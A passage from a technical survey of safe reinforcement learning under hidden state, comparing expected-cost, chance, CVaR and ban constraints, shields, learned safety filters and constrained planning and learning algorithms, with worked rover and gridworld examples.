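- An almost-sure limit on the total is transformable into almost-sure per-step limits that vary over time.
- An undiscounted budget on the expected number of unsafe steps is a conservative approximation of a limit on the probability of entering any unsafe state.

The per-step limits in these proofs equal whatever is left of the budget. With a budget of 5 and no discounting, an agent that has already incurred a cost of 2 may incur at most 3 in the next step. For an expected-cost budget, the average amount left depends on the policy, so the result is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a run has two steps and the budget is 1. A policy may incur a cost of 1 in either the first step or the second. Fixed limits that allow both choices must permit a cost of 1 in each step, so they also allow a policy that incurs a total cost of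 2.

Since costs are never negative, an expected-cost budget of $d$ keeps the probability of a cost of $m$ or more at or below $d/m$. A budget of 1 therefore allows at most 10% of runs to cost 10 or more. Lowering that bound to 0.5% would require a budget of 0.05, which rules out even the harmless steady policy. A CVaR limit is more informative. A limit of 10 over the worst 5% of runs keeps the probability of exceeding 10 at or below 5%, because if more than 5% of runs cost over 10, the worst 5% would average over 10. It also keeps the expected cost at or below 10.

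### From expected violations to the probability of any violation

The most useful relation for a designer is that the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violations. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in a run. Then

$$P(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{H} P(s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[N].$$

The probability that a run contains at least one violation is never more than the expected number of violations in that run, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This holds even if the violations are not independent. A designer can therefore enforce a limit of one bad run in 1,000 by using an ordinary constrained method with a budget of 0.001 expected violations per run.

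The bound can be very loose, as the exact relation shows:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = P(N \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1]$$

The last factor is the average number of unsafe steps in runs that have any. It is close to 1 when violations are brief, rare and independent. An agent with a 0.0001 probability of a violation in each of 1,000 steps has 0.1 expected violations and a 9.5% chance of at least one. But if a robot falls into a ditch in one run out of 1,000 and stays there for 50 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, or 50 times the probability of falling in. To meet a budget of 0.001, the robot could fall in only once in 50,000 runs, and it might have to give up a lot of reward to be that careful.

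The designer can make the expected cost equal the probability of a violation by assigning a cost of 1 to the first unsafe step and 0 to every other step. The cost function then has to depend on whether a violation has already occurred in the run. This scheme also gives the robot no reason to climb out of the ditch or avoid another, so if the harm can recur, it is better to assign a cost once per incident.

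The bound does not hold when costs are discounted, because even a violation that is certain to happen adds little to the discounted cost if it comes late in the run. Wachi and colleagues' theorem therefore requires a discount factor of 1.

### What the alternatives cost to compute

Expected-cost constraints are much easier to work with. If the agent can observe the state and may randomize, linear programming finds the best policy within the budget in polynomial time. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, points out that finding the best policy is NP-hard under chance and almost-sure constraints, even when the agent may randomize.

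McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm for problems with finitely many states. It finds a policy whose reward is at least that of the best feasible policy and which exceeds the constraint's limit by at most a chosen tolerance. This was the first such result for chance constraints, which researchers had introduced more than a decade earlier. The tolerance is a limitation when harm is rare. With a tolerance of 0.01, a 0.5% limit on the probability of a bad run becomes 1.5%. A smaller tolerance makes the algorithm slower.

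Jiang and colleagues enforce a chance constraint with a penalty. The agent keeps track of its accumulated cost, and if the total for a run exceeds the cap $m$, it loses $\lambda$ times that total. They prove that the best policy under this penalty exceeds the cap with probability at most $\delta$ if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{safe}}}{\delta\, m},$$

where $R_{\text{free}}$ is the best expected reward without any constraint and $R_{\text{safe}}$ is the best among policies that never exceed the cap. Applied to the rover with a cap of 5 and a 10% limit, this gives $\lambda = 4/(0.1 \times 5) = 8$. After a "clear" reading, the rover would then gain 4 points by entering tunnel A and lose $0.2 \times 10 \times 8 = 16$ on average, so it never enters. Yet entering after a "clear" reading hits rocks in exactly 10% of runs and is therefore allowed. The formula gives a safe weight,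 but it can be far too cautious.

### Tail limits when the state is hidden

For an expected-cost budget, the agent needs only average costs, which it can compute from its belief. For a chance constraint, it also needs the distribution of the cost incurred so far. After crossing tunnel A on a "clear" reading, the rover has to track the 20% chance that the crossing cost 10, not just the average of 2. Over a long run, the agent must track a joint distribution over hidden states and accumulated costs, which is much larger than a belief.

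Chance-constrained POMDPs are simpler because they only limit the probability of entering certain bad states. The RAO\* algorithm (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) searches the tree of possible beliefs for the best deterministic policy within such a limit. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) shows that stopping RAO\* early can be dangerous, because it may treat unexplored branches as risk-free. In the paper's example, the limit is 2/3 and the algorithm estimates a policy's risk as 1/4, but the true risk is 3/4 because an unexplored branch adds 1/2.

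The RAMCP algorithm maximizes the expected payoff while limiting the probability that the payoff falls below a threshold. The motivating example is a choice between a 1% chance of 10,000 and a 99% chance of 100. The averages are 100 and 99, so an agent that maximizes only the average takes the 1% chance. RAMCP's risk estimate starts at 100% and falls only as the algorithm finds histories that reach the threshold, so stopping it early makes it too cautious. If it can't find a policy within the limit, it can report this and fall back on the least risky policy it has found.

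Chatterjee and colleagues tested RAMCP on a simulated robot that performs risky tasks in a maze without knowing exactly where it is. With a 41% limit on the probability of a low payoff, the robot earned 1,167 on average, compared with 645 for a version that could not randomize. In a smaller maze with a 30% limit, the figures were 696 and 107. Randomizing helped in both mazes, but these limits are far looser than a serious safety requirement would be. RAMCP also assumes that the agent can observe its rewards. If it couldn't, it would have to maintain beliefs over its accumulated payoff, which takes more computation. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) plans under a chance constraint using learned estimates of the probability of failure, so its safety depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

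*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) adapted three POMDP planners to iterated CVaR, which applies CVaR again at every step. The adapted planners had lower tail risk than the originals on standard test problems. Iterated CVaR can be much stricter than CVaR over whole runs. For example, suppose a run has two steps, each with an independent 10% chance of a cost of 1. CVaR over whole runs is 1.1, the average total cost of the worst 10% of runs. Iterated CVaR is 2, because it combines the worst 10% of outcomes at each step, even though both steps incur the cost in only 1% of runs.

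*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) instead applies CVaR to the immediate cost. Hidden state can give this cost a tail even if nothing in the environment is random. For example, after one "clear" reading, tunnel A has an expected cost of 2, but the worst 20% of such crossings cost 10 each. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) notes that researchers have sped up planning for expected values but have largely neglected risk-averse planning.

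### Shields

A ban requires less knowledge than a tail limit. To make sure that something never happens, the agent doesn't need to know how likely each hidden state is, only which ones are still possible. If $B$ is the set of possible states, and the agent then takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the new set is

$$B' = \{\, s' : T(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } Z(o \mid s') > 0 \,\}.$$

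A shield uses this set to block any action that could lead to a forbidden state, or to a situation in which the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding one. The agent learns and acts freely among the remaining actions, so the ban holds during training as well as afterwards.

The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the environment into parts, compute a shield for each and allow only the actions that all the shields permit. They prove that the combined shield enforces the ban if the parts cover every state and the model contains every transition that can happen in the real environment. They test it on tasks such as crossing a grid with hidden traps and guiding a rover with noisy position and fuel sensors.

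| Agent | Violations during training | Violations after training | Successful runs during training | Successful runs after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| One shield for the whole environment | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Combined smaller shields | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

The shielded agents succeeded more often and more safely. Carr and colleagues explain that a shielded agent survives longer in each run, which helps it learn when rewards are rare.

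They say their method scales to environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but the sizes they list show a smaller gain. A single shield was feasible for up to 10,368 states, and the largest environment of known size that needed the combined method had 49,235, which is still tiny compared with a company's file system. Shields also have the same weakness as any strict ban. An imperfect sensor never rules out rocks, so a shield would keep the rover out of tunnel A permanently.

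Some harms need a ban because an average doesn't describe them properly. Suppose a robot has a battery capacity of 10 and the trip to the next charger uses either 6 or 12 units with equal probability. The expected consumption of 9 is within capacity, but the robot runs out of power on half of its trips. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) makes this point about limits on expected consumption. McMahan's paper includes "anytime" constraints, which limit the running total at every step. These add nothing to a limit on the final total when costs only accumulate, but they matter for a resource that the agent can replenish.

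Ajdarów and colleagues compute the lowest battery level at which each action is safe, given the states the agent may be in. The agent has to recognize charging stations and read its battery level to within a known error. They tested the same planner with and without a shield based on these levels.

| Task | Kept power, with shield | Kept power, without | Reached goal, with shield | Reached goal, without |
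|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, 8×8 grid | 100% | 61% | 98% | 60% |
| Underwater vehicle, 20×20 grid | 100% | 6% | 87% | 5% |
| Electric car in Manhattan | 100% | 99% | 50% | 56% |

The unshielded planner was a weak baseline because it didn't track its battery level, even though running out of power counted as a breakdown. A planner with a limit on expected consumption would have been a more informative comparison.

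In Manhattan, the shielded car reached its goal less often. Ajdarów and colleagues explain that the shield forbids a quick route with a small risk of running out of power. The difference was six percentage points with 100 runs per planner, which could be chance, but the explanation is plausible. An owner who can call a tow truck might well prefer the quick route.

### Safety filters for language-model agents

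A shield needs a complete list of possible transitions, which nobody has for the web or a busy road. A safety filter can learn to predict danger instead. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a filter called ReGuard for agents based on language models. The designer defines a margin $\ell(s)$, the distance from failure, such as the money left before a shopping cart goes over budget. The filter then estimates the best worst moment that any policy could still achieve:

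$$V = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t)$$

With a minimum, unlike an expected total, good steps can't compensate for a single failure. If the agent proposes an action that would leave the estimated margin at or below zero, ReGuard replaces it with a recovery action.

Most filters for language models can only refuse. In a simulated driving task, a filter of this kind had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before each crash. The agent reached its destination no more often than without a filter. A car that is about to hit something needs to steer or brake, so refusing to act may cause the accident.

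When ReGuard's recovery policy drove the simulated car itself, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A version that could see the true state failed in 13%, and GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024, failed in 68%. In a shopping test, the agent had to remove items from a cart to get it under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, and the model ReGuard was built on succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to tell these methods apart.

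ReGuard improves safety but doesn't enforce a ban. It correctly flagged only 56% of unsafe actions in the driving task, because it overestimated its ability to recover. It also handles hidden state less strictly than a shield does. Pandya and colleagues note that a strict version would have to check every state compatible with the observations, whereas their formulation uses a single estimate. The filter needs a simulator that reports real outcomes, and it can enforce only the safety rule it was trained on.

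### Matching the limit to the harm

An average suits harm that is frequent, recoverable and additive, such as short delays or files that staff can restore. Ten small losses are then about as bad as one loss ten times the size, and an operator with thousands of independent runs will see a total close to the expected one. Constraints on the average also have the best algorithms and are the simplest to handle when some of the state is hidden. The main argument against them is that a low average doesn't help the people who are harmed, such as the one customer in 100 who loses a whole archive while the others lose no files.

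A chance constraint is easy to explain to a customer or regulator. It works well when crossing a threshold is itself the harm, as with a legal limit, but badly when further harm beyond the threshold still matters. For example, once an agent has leaked enough records to exceed the threshold, the constraint gives it no reason to protect the rest.

CVaR depends on how large the worst losses are, so it is better for losses that vary widely in size. But the designer has to choose both the fraction of worst outcomes to average and the unit, such as a run or a day. For example, the file-cleaning agent deletes a needed file in all 10,000 runs on one day in 1,000. Each run costs at most 1, so CVaR over single runs is the same as if the deletions were independent. But if the unit is a day, the worst 1% of days average 1,000 lost files, compared with about 19 if the deletions are independent.

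A ban is best for irreversible harm that the agent can avoid without giving up much of its task. The file-cleaning agent can move files to an archive, so the company loses little by forbidding permanent deletion. A ban also protects each run separately and doesn't require estimating a small probability. But it forbids a useful action however small the risk, and Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually reduce reward. If every useful action carries some risk, a very low chance limit is more practical than a ban.

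A designer can combine these limits. The file-cleaning agent might have an expected-cost budget for restorable files, a chance constraint on leaks and a ban on permanent deletion. McMahan's algorithm can handle this combination, but only if the agent sees the full state.

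## Finding a policy that meets the budget

A budget on expected cost is easier to plan for than a tail limit because expected reward and expected cost both depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. When the agent can observe the state, the planning problem is therefore a linear program. Methods for hidden state build on the same idea.

### Counting how often each action occurs

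The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\nu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Expected reward and expected cost are then weighted sums of the same shares:

$$(1-\gamma)\,J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\nu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad (1-\gamma)\,J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\nu^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

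A tail limit has no such formula, because two policies with the same occupancy measure can have very different worst runs.

Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that for every policy, including those that use memory, some policy that looks only at the current state has the same occupancy measure. In his two-state example, the agent can stay on the left or move right for good. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent starts on the left and tosses a coin. On heads it moves right at once, and on tails it waits one step first. The shares of discounted time are 0.05 for waiting, 0.095 for moving and 0.855 for being on the right. This agent has to remember whether it has already waited. An agent without memory that moves right with probability $0.095/(0.05+0.095) \approx 0.66$ at every step on the left has the same shares, and so the same expected reward and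 cost.

The designer can therefore search over shares instead of policies. The best ones solve a linear program, a type of problem that standard software handles well even with many thousands of unknowns:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\nu \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d,\\
& \sum_{a}\nu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\nu(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'
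\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. The last line requires the time spent in each state to match how often runs start there and how often actions lead there. Dividing $\nu(s,a)$ by the total share of state $s$ turns the solution into a policy.

With a single budget, the designer can first check whether any policy meets it by minimizing the expected cost and ignoring the reward. If the minimum is above $d$, no policy is feasible. The linear program relies on reward and cost having the same discount factor. Szepesvári cites a 2000 result by Feinberg that checking feasibility becomes NP-hard when there are many constraints, each with a different discount factor.

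### Why the best policy may toss a coin

When the state is hidden, beliefs take the place of states. The rover that takes one sensor reading has only two possible beliefs when it chooses a tunnel, so its linear program has two unknowns. Let $x$ be the share of runs in which the sensor reads "rocky" and the rover enters tunnel A anyway, and let $y$ be the share in which it reads "clear" and the rover enters. With a budget of 3, the problem is

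$$\max\; 4x + 4y \quad\text{subject to}\quad 8x + 2y \le 3,\quad 0 \le x \le 0.5,\quad 0 \le y \le 0.5 .$$

Entering after a "clear" reading earns 2 points per unit of expected cost, compared with half a point after a "rocky" reading. The rover should therefore use the budget on "clear" readings first. Entering after all of them uses 1 unit. Because the remaining 2 units cover only half of the "rocky" readings ($x = 0.25$), the best policy is the coin-tossing one.

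If the budget were 1 unit larger, the rover could enter after more "rocky" readings and earn 0.5 more reward. The Lagrange multiplier is this extra reward per unit of budget.

A rover that may not randomize must accept or reject each option as a whole. Its best policy is to enter only after "clear" readings, which earns 2 points instead of 3 and leaves 2 units of the budget unused. Choosing whole options that fit under a limit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (Khonji, Jasour and Williams, 2019) uses this problem to prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when a run has only two steps and the agent sees the full state.

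Khonji and colleagues also give an algorithm for designers who rule out random decisions. For runs of a short fixed length, it finds a deterministic policy whose reward is within a chosen percentage of the best deterministic policy's. It saves time by rounding the rewards but leaves the costs exact, so the policy stays within the budget. However, the algorithm has to consider every possible sequence of actions and observations. With four actions and five observations, there are about 670,000 sequences over five steps but 2 trillion over ten. Khonji and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car needs to plan only about ten seconds ahead, but that takes ten steps even at one decision per second.

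### Adjusting the multiplier step by step

The linear program is impractical when there are too many states or beliefs to list, or when the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities. The usual alternative starts from the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

With $\lambda$ held constant, maximizing $L$ is the same as using a fixed penalty. A primal-dual method also searches for the right $\lambda$ by repeating three steps:

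1. Find a policy that does well on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, or improve the current one.
2. Estimate the policy's expected cost $J_c$.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\bigr)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. For the rover with a budget of 3, a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the first five rounds are:

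| Round | $\lambda$ | Best policy | Expected cost | Cost minus budget | Next $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always enter A | 5 | +2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Always enter A | 5 | +2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Always enter A | 5 | +2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Enter only after "clear" | 1 | −2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | Always enter A | 5 | +2 | 0.6 |

From here on, the method alternates between the same two policies, and neither has an expected cost of 3. A smaller step size doesn't help, because the best policy still switches whenever $\lambda$ crosses 0.5. But the expected cost averaged over all rounds approaches the budget. It is 3.4 after 10 rounds, 3.04 after 100 and 3.004 after 1,000, while the average extra reward approaches the optimum of 3.

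The reason is simple bookkeeping. Every round adds at least $\eta$ times the excess cost to $\lambda$, so after $K$ rounds starting from $\lambda = 0$,

$$\text{average excess cost} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_K}{\eta K}.$$

As long as $\lambda$ doesn't keep growing, the average excess shrinks toward zero. This argument applies only to the average, so the last policy may still be well over the budget.

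### Column generation: planning with a known model

If the designer has a model of the environment, column generation can find the right mixture directly. Yost and Washburn introduced the method for this kind of problem in 2000, and Walraven and Spaan (2018), in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*, proved that it finds the best feasible solution. It builds up a list of policies as follows:

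1. Start the list with the policy that has the lowest expected cost.
2. Use a small linear program to find the mixture of listed policies with the highest expected reward within the budget. The solution also gives the multiplier $\lambda$.
3. Solve an ordinary POMDP, without a constraint, in which the reward is $r - \lambda c$.
4. Compute the expected reward and cost of the resulting policy and add it to the list.
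5. Go back to step 2, and stop when $\lambda$ no longer changes.

Each round also gives an upper limit on what any feasible policy could earn, namely $\lambda d$ plus the best value found in step 3. For the rover with a budget of 3, three rounds are enough:

| Round | Best mixture so far | Its extra reward | $\lambda$ | Policy found in step 3 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never enter A | 0 | 0 | Always enter A | 4 |
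| 2 | 40% never, 60% always | 2.4 | 0.8 | Enter only after "clear" | 3.6 |
| 3 | 50% only after "clear", 50% always | 3 | 0.5 | Nothing better | 3 |

The mixture's reward equals the upper limit of 3, so the mixture is optimal. The rover picks one of its two policies at random before each run and follows it to the end.

A single agent never needs more than two policies in its mixture. The small linear program has two constraints, the budget and the rule that the probabilities add up to 1, and a linear program has an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than constraints. By the same argument, when independent agents share a budget, as when a road authority plans maintenance for several bridges, at most one agent has to randomize. Once $\lambda$ is known, the planner can solve each agent's problem separately, and the agents don't need to communicate while they work.

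Step 3 is the difficult part. Solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard, so Walraven and Spaan use an approximate solver with a time limit. They convert its result into a policy graph, a flowchart in which each node specifies an action and each observation leads to another node. The graph may perform slightly worse than the original policy, but a computer can calculate its expected reward and cost exactly. If the model is right, the mixture therefore stays within the budget even when none of its policies is optimal, and the approximation reduces only the reward.

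They tested the method on robots that earn 1,000 points for reaching a goal within ten steps, with a budget on the expected number of moves. The comparison method, CALP, solves a linear program over a finite set of beliefs and had at least as much computing time. With a budget of four moves, the results in three of the mazes were:

| Maze | Reward, column generation | Upper limit | Reward, CALP |
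|---|---|---|---|
| 4x3 | 816 | 816 | 811 |
| Maze20 | 182 | 197 | 62 |
| Hallway | 240 | 342 | 89 |

In Hallway, the upper limit doesn't rule out a much better policy, but it bounds how much reward might be missing. In a separate test with six bridges, reducing the budget from 80% to 20% of the cost an unconstrained planner would incur lowered the expected reward by only 11%. At the lower budget, the expected cost was 572, with a standard deviation of 82 between runs.

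Point-based methods save computation by computing values only at selected beliefs, but the constrained version by Kim and colleagues (2011) does not guarantee a policy that meets the budget. Monte Carlo tree search simulates possible futures from the current belief as the agent operates. It often finds a good solution quickly, according to *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022).

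### Learning from a window of recent history

An agent that doesn't know the transition and observation probabilities can't compute a belief. Zaccaria and colleagues let it act on a window of recent history instead. A window of length $l$ contains the latest $l+1$ observations and the $l$ actions between them. There are finitely many windows, so their algorithm can treat each one as a state of a constrained MDP and adjust a multiplier as described above.

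However, what happened before the window may still matter, as it does for the rover that acts only on its latest reading, so a policy that meets the budget in the window model may exceed it in reality.

To limit this error, Zaccaria and colleagues assume that old information loses its relevance at a steady rate, a condition called filter stability. Take any two histories $h$ and $h'$, and add the same action $a$ and observation $o$ to both. For some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the resulting beliefs must satisfy

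$$\bigl\| b^{h,a,o} - b^{h',a,o} \bigr\| \;\le\; (1-\kappa)\,\bigl\| b^{h} - b^{h'} \bigr\| ,$$

where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With $\kappa = 0.5$, each step at least halves the disagreement. After $l$ steps, the belief based on the window differs from the belief based on the full history by at most $(1-\kappa)^l$.

This is a strong assumption, and the rover violates it. If one history gives a belief of 0.5 that tunnel A is rocky and another gives 0.8, a "clear" reading changes these to 0.2 and 0.5, which are just as far apart. The terrain never changes, so old readings stay as informative as new ones. For $\kappa$ to reach 0.5 with this sensor, the terrain would have to be redrawn at random in more than half of all steps. A sufficient condition for filter stability likewise requires the hidden state to change randomly enough relative to how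 informative the observations are. A robot among moving people is more likely to meet this condition than an agent that deletes files, because the important facts hidden from that agent, such as whether a file is the only copy of a contract, may stay the same for years.

### From belief error to a tighter budget

When costs and rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, an error in the belief affects each step in two ways. It changes the step's expected cost by at most $2(1-\kappa)^l$. It also changes the predicted probabilities of the next observation by up to the same amount in total, and this error applies to all future cost, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Together, the two effects come to at most $2(1-\kappa)^l/(1-\gamma)$ per step. Adding them up over a discounted run divides by $1-\gamma$ once more:

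$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For any policy that acts on windows, the expected cost in the window model is within $\delta(l)$ of the real expected cost, and the same bound holds for the reward. Any such policy that meets a budget of $d - \delta(l)$ in the window model therefore meets the original budget $d$ in reality.

The error falls quickly as the window gets longer, but the number of windows rises even faster. With $\kappa = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$, five observations and four actions, the figures are:

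| Window length $l$ | Error bound $\delta(l)$ | Number of full windows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | 800,000 |
| 8 | 0.78 | $1.3\times10^{11}$ |
| 11 | 0.098 | $1.0\times10^{15}$ |
| 19 | 0.0004 | $2.6\times10^{25}$ |

The total discounted cost can't exceed 10 here, so the bound for $l = 4$ is useless. An error below 0.1 needs $l = 11$ and about $10^{15}$ windows. Storing one eight-byte number for every window and action would take about 33 petabytes.

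Small budgets make this worse. The method needs a policy whose real cost is more than $2\delta(l)$ below the budget, and costs can't be negative, so the budget must be larger than $2\delta(l)$. A budget of 0.001 expected violations then requires a window of at least 19 steps.

The bound on lost reward is looser than the bound on cost. Suppose some policy's cost is 0.5 below the original budget. With $l = 11$, tightening the budget guarantees safety in the window model, but the best reward there could still be up to 6.5 below the true optimum, out of a maximum of 10. Bringing this bound below 0.1 takes a window of 17 steps.

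### The learning algorithm and its bounds

The algorithm starts with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability and a multiplier of zero. In each of $K$ rounds, it does the following:

1. From runs in the real environment, estimate the current policy's total cost and, for every window $g$ and action $a$, the value $Q(g,a)$, which is the expected future reward minus $\lambda$ times the expected future cost.
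2. Multiply the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta_1 Q(g,a))$, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Add $\eta_2$ times the excess over the tightened budget to $\lambda$, and keep the result between 0 and a fixed maximum.

The second step changes the policy gradually, whereas the rover's policy jumped from one extreme to the other. For example, if two actions are equally likely, their values differ by 2 and $\eta_1$ is 0.1, the better action's probability rises from 50% to 55%.

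Let $\delta_{\text{est}}$ be the average error of the estimates in step 1, and let $\xi$ be the margin by which some policy can stay below the tightened budget in the window model. Up to constant factors, Zaccaria and colleagues prove that

$$\text{average violation} \;\lesssim\; \delta_{\text{est}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{A}|}{K}},$$

$$\text{average reward loss} \;\lesssim\; \delta(l) + \frac{\delta_{\text{est}} + \delta(l)}{\xi} + \frac{1}{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{A}|}{K}},$$

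where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Both compare the learned policies with the real problem, including its hidden state. Halving the last term takes four times as many rounds.

The constant factors are large. With four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a margin of 0.3, the full formula allows a violation of up to about $359/\sqrt{K}$, even with perfect estimates. Guaranteeing a violation below 0.1 would take about 13 million rounds, but the experiments used at most 10,000. The estimates also need data. For a fixed window, halving the part of the error that more data can remove takes roughly 16 times as many steps in the environment, assuming the agent keeps trying all relevant actions, which the algorithm doesn't ensure by itself.

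### The price of hidden state in a gridworld

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 7×7 grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and a cost of 1 for each step on an unsafe square. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost budget is 0.692. The agent observes one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", rather than its position, and 10% of the time the label is random. The environment also replaces the agent's chosen direction with a random one 30% of the time.

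For reference, they computed near-optimal policies using planners that know the model:

| Situation | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, with the budget | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Hidden state, no budget | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Visible state, with the budget | 4.162 | 0.692 |

When the state is hidden, imposing the budget reduces the expected cost by 47% and the reward by 12%. Under the same budget, hiding the state reduces the reward by 18%. In this task, the agent would gain more reward from knowing its position than from being free to ignore the unsafe squares. The hidden-state policy also looks more cautious, because on some unsafe squares it heads for the edge of the grid, whereas the agent that knows its position takes the central corridor.

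The planner for the first row uses a Lagrangian method. It solves the problem at several multipliers, narrows their range by bisection, and mixes a policy that meets the budget with one that exceeds it. The mixture stays slightly below the budget to allow for sampling error, and this margin accounts for a small part of the difference in reward.

The learning algorithm did less well. After 10,000 rounds, its policies were over budget at every window length:

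| Window length | Average reward | Average cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

Longer windows improved both reward and safety, as the theory predicts. But even at length 4, the expected cost was about 0.93, or 34% over the budget, and the reward was still below the planner's. The cost was over budget partly because these runs used the original budget instead of the tightened one. The tightened budget depends on $\kappa$, which the experimenters didn't know and a designer usually won't know. In a separate test with windows of length 3, lowering the budget reduced both the cost and the reward.

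The main experiments also used exact values in the window model. When the algorithm estimated them from sampled runs, its results were generally worse. The step sizes from the theorem reduced the violations further, but they made the policy updates hundreds to thousands of times smaller, so the reward improved much more slowly.

### The average policy and the final one

The theorem's most important limit is that it covers only the average over all $K$ policies produced during training. It doesn't guarantee that the last policy, which a designer would normally deploy, meets the budget. The rover's multiplier method satisfies the same kind of guarantee, but its final policy has an expected cost of either 1 or 5, depending on when training stops.

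A designer can deploy the average by keeping all $K$ policies and drawing one at random before each run. Zaccaria and colleagues evaluated their results this way. However, keeping every policy is awkward when they are large, and some runs will use an early policy from before the agent learned to avoid harm.

Another option is to merge the policies into one, but averaging their action probabilities gives the wrong result. In the two-state example with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose one policy moves right at once and the other never moves. Averaging their probabilities gives an agent that moves right with probability 0.5 at each step, so it soon leaves the left state. An equal mixture of the two policies spends 55% of its discounted time on the left. Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures gives the probability of moving right that matches this mixture, which is only $0.05/0.55 \approx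 0.09$. An agent that learns by trial and error would have to estimate these measures first.

Zaccaria and colleagues say a key direction for future work is to combine guarantees for the final policy with safe behavior during training. As starting points, they cite Ding and colleagues (2023) on convergence of the final policy and Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) on safe exploration. Both papers study constrained MDPs, where the agent sees the state.

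### Staying within the budget while learning

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the expected cost within the budget in every training episode, with high probability. The agent sees the state but doesn't know how its actions affect the state. It starts with enough prior knowledge to identify at least one policy that is safe under every plausible version of the environment. It then draws many models that fit its prior knowledge and data, and uses a policy only if that policy meets a tightened budget in all of them. As the agent collects data, the models become more alike and it can try less conservative policies.

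The guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth, which can take many samples. If one model in 22,000 is close enough, the agent needs about 66,000 samples to be 95% sure of having one. The proven requirement grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so doubling the variables would raise it to about 1.5 billion samples. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples were enough in practice, including on a real robot, but the guarantee doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

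Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study an agent that runs continuously under a limit on its long-run average cost. They prove that, with high probability, both the total lost reward and the total violation grow no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, so the bound on the average violation per step falls roughly tenfold when the agent runs a hundred times longer. This guarantee covers the costs the agent actually incurs, unlike a guarantee over many training policies. But the total violation is a signed sum, so a long period under the limit can offset a harmful period over it.

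Yu and colleagues add the running total of violations to the state rather than use a moving multiplier, because each change to the multiplier also changes the reward the agent is learning to maximize. The penalty for further violations rises with the total, up to a fixed maximum, while the reward function stays the same. This works because the agent sees the state and knows the cost function, so it can compute the total. An agent that sees only part of the state often can't compute it, as with the rover that crosses a tunnel and can't inspect its wheels.

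## Whether the budget still holds partway through a run

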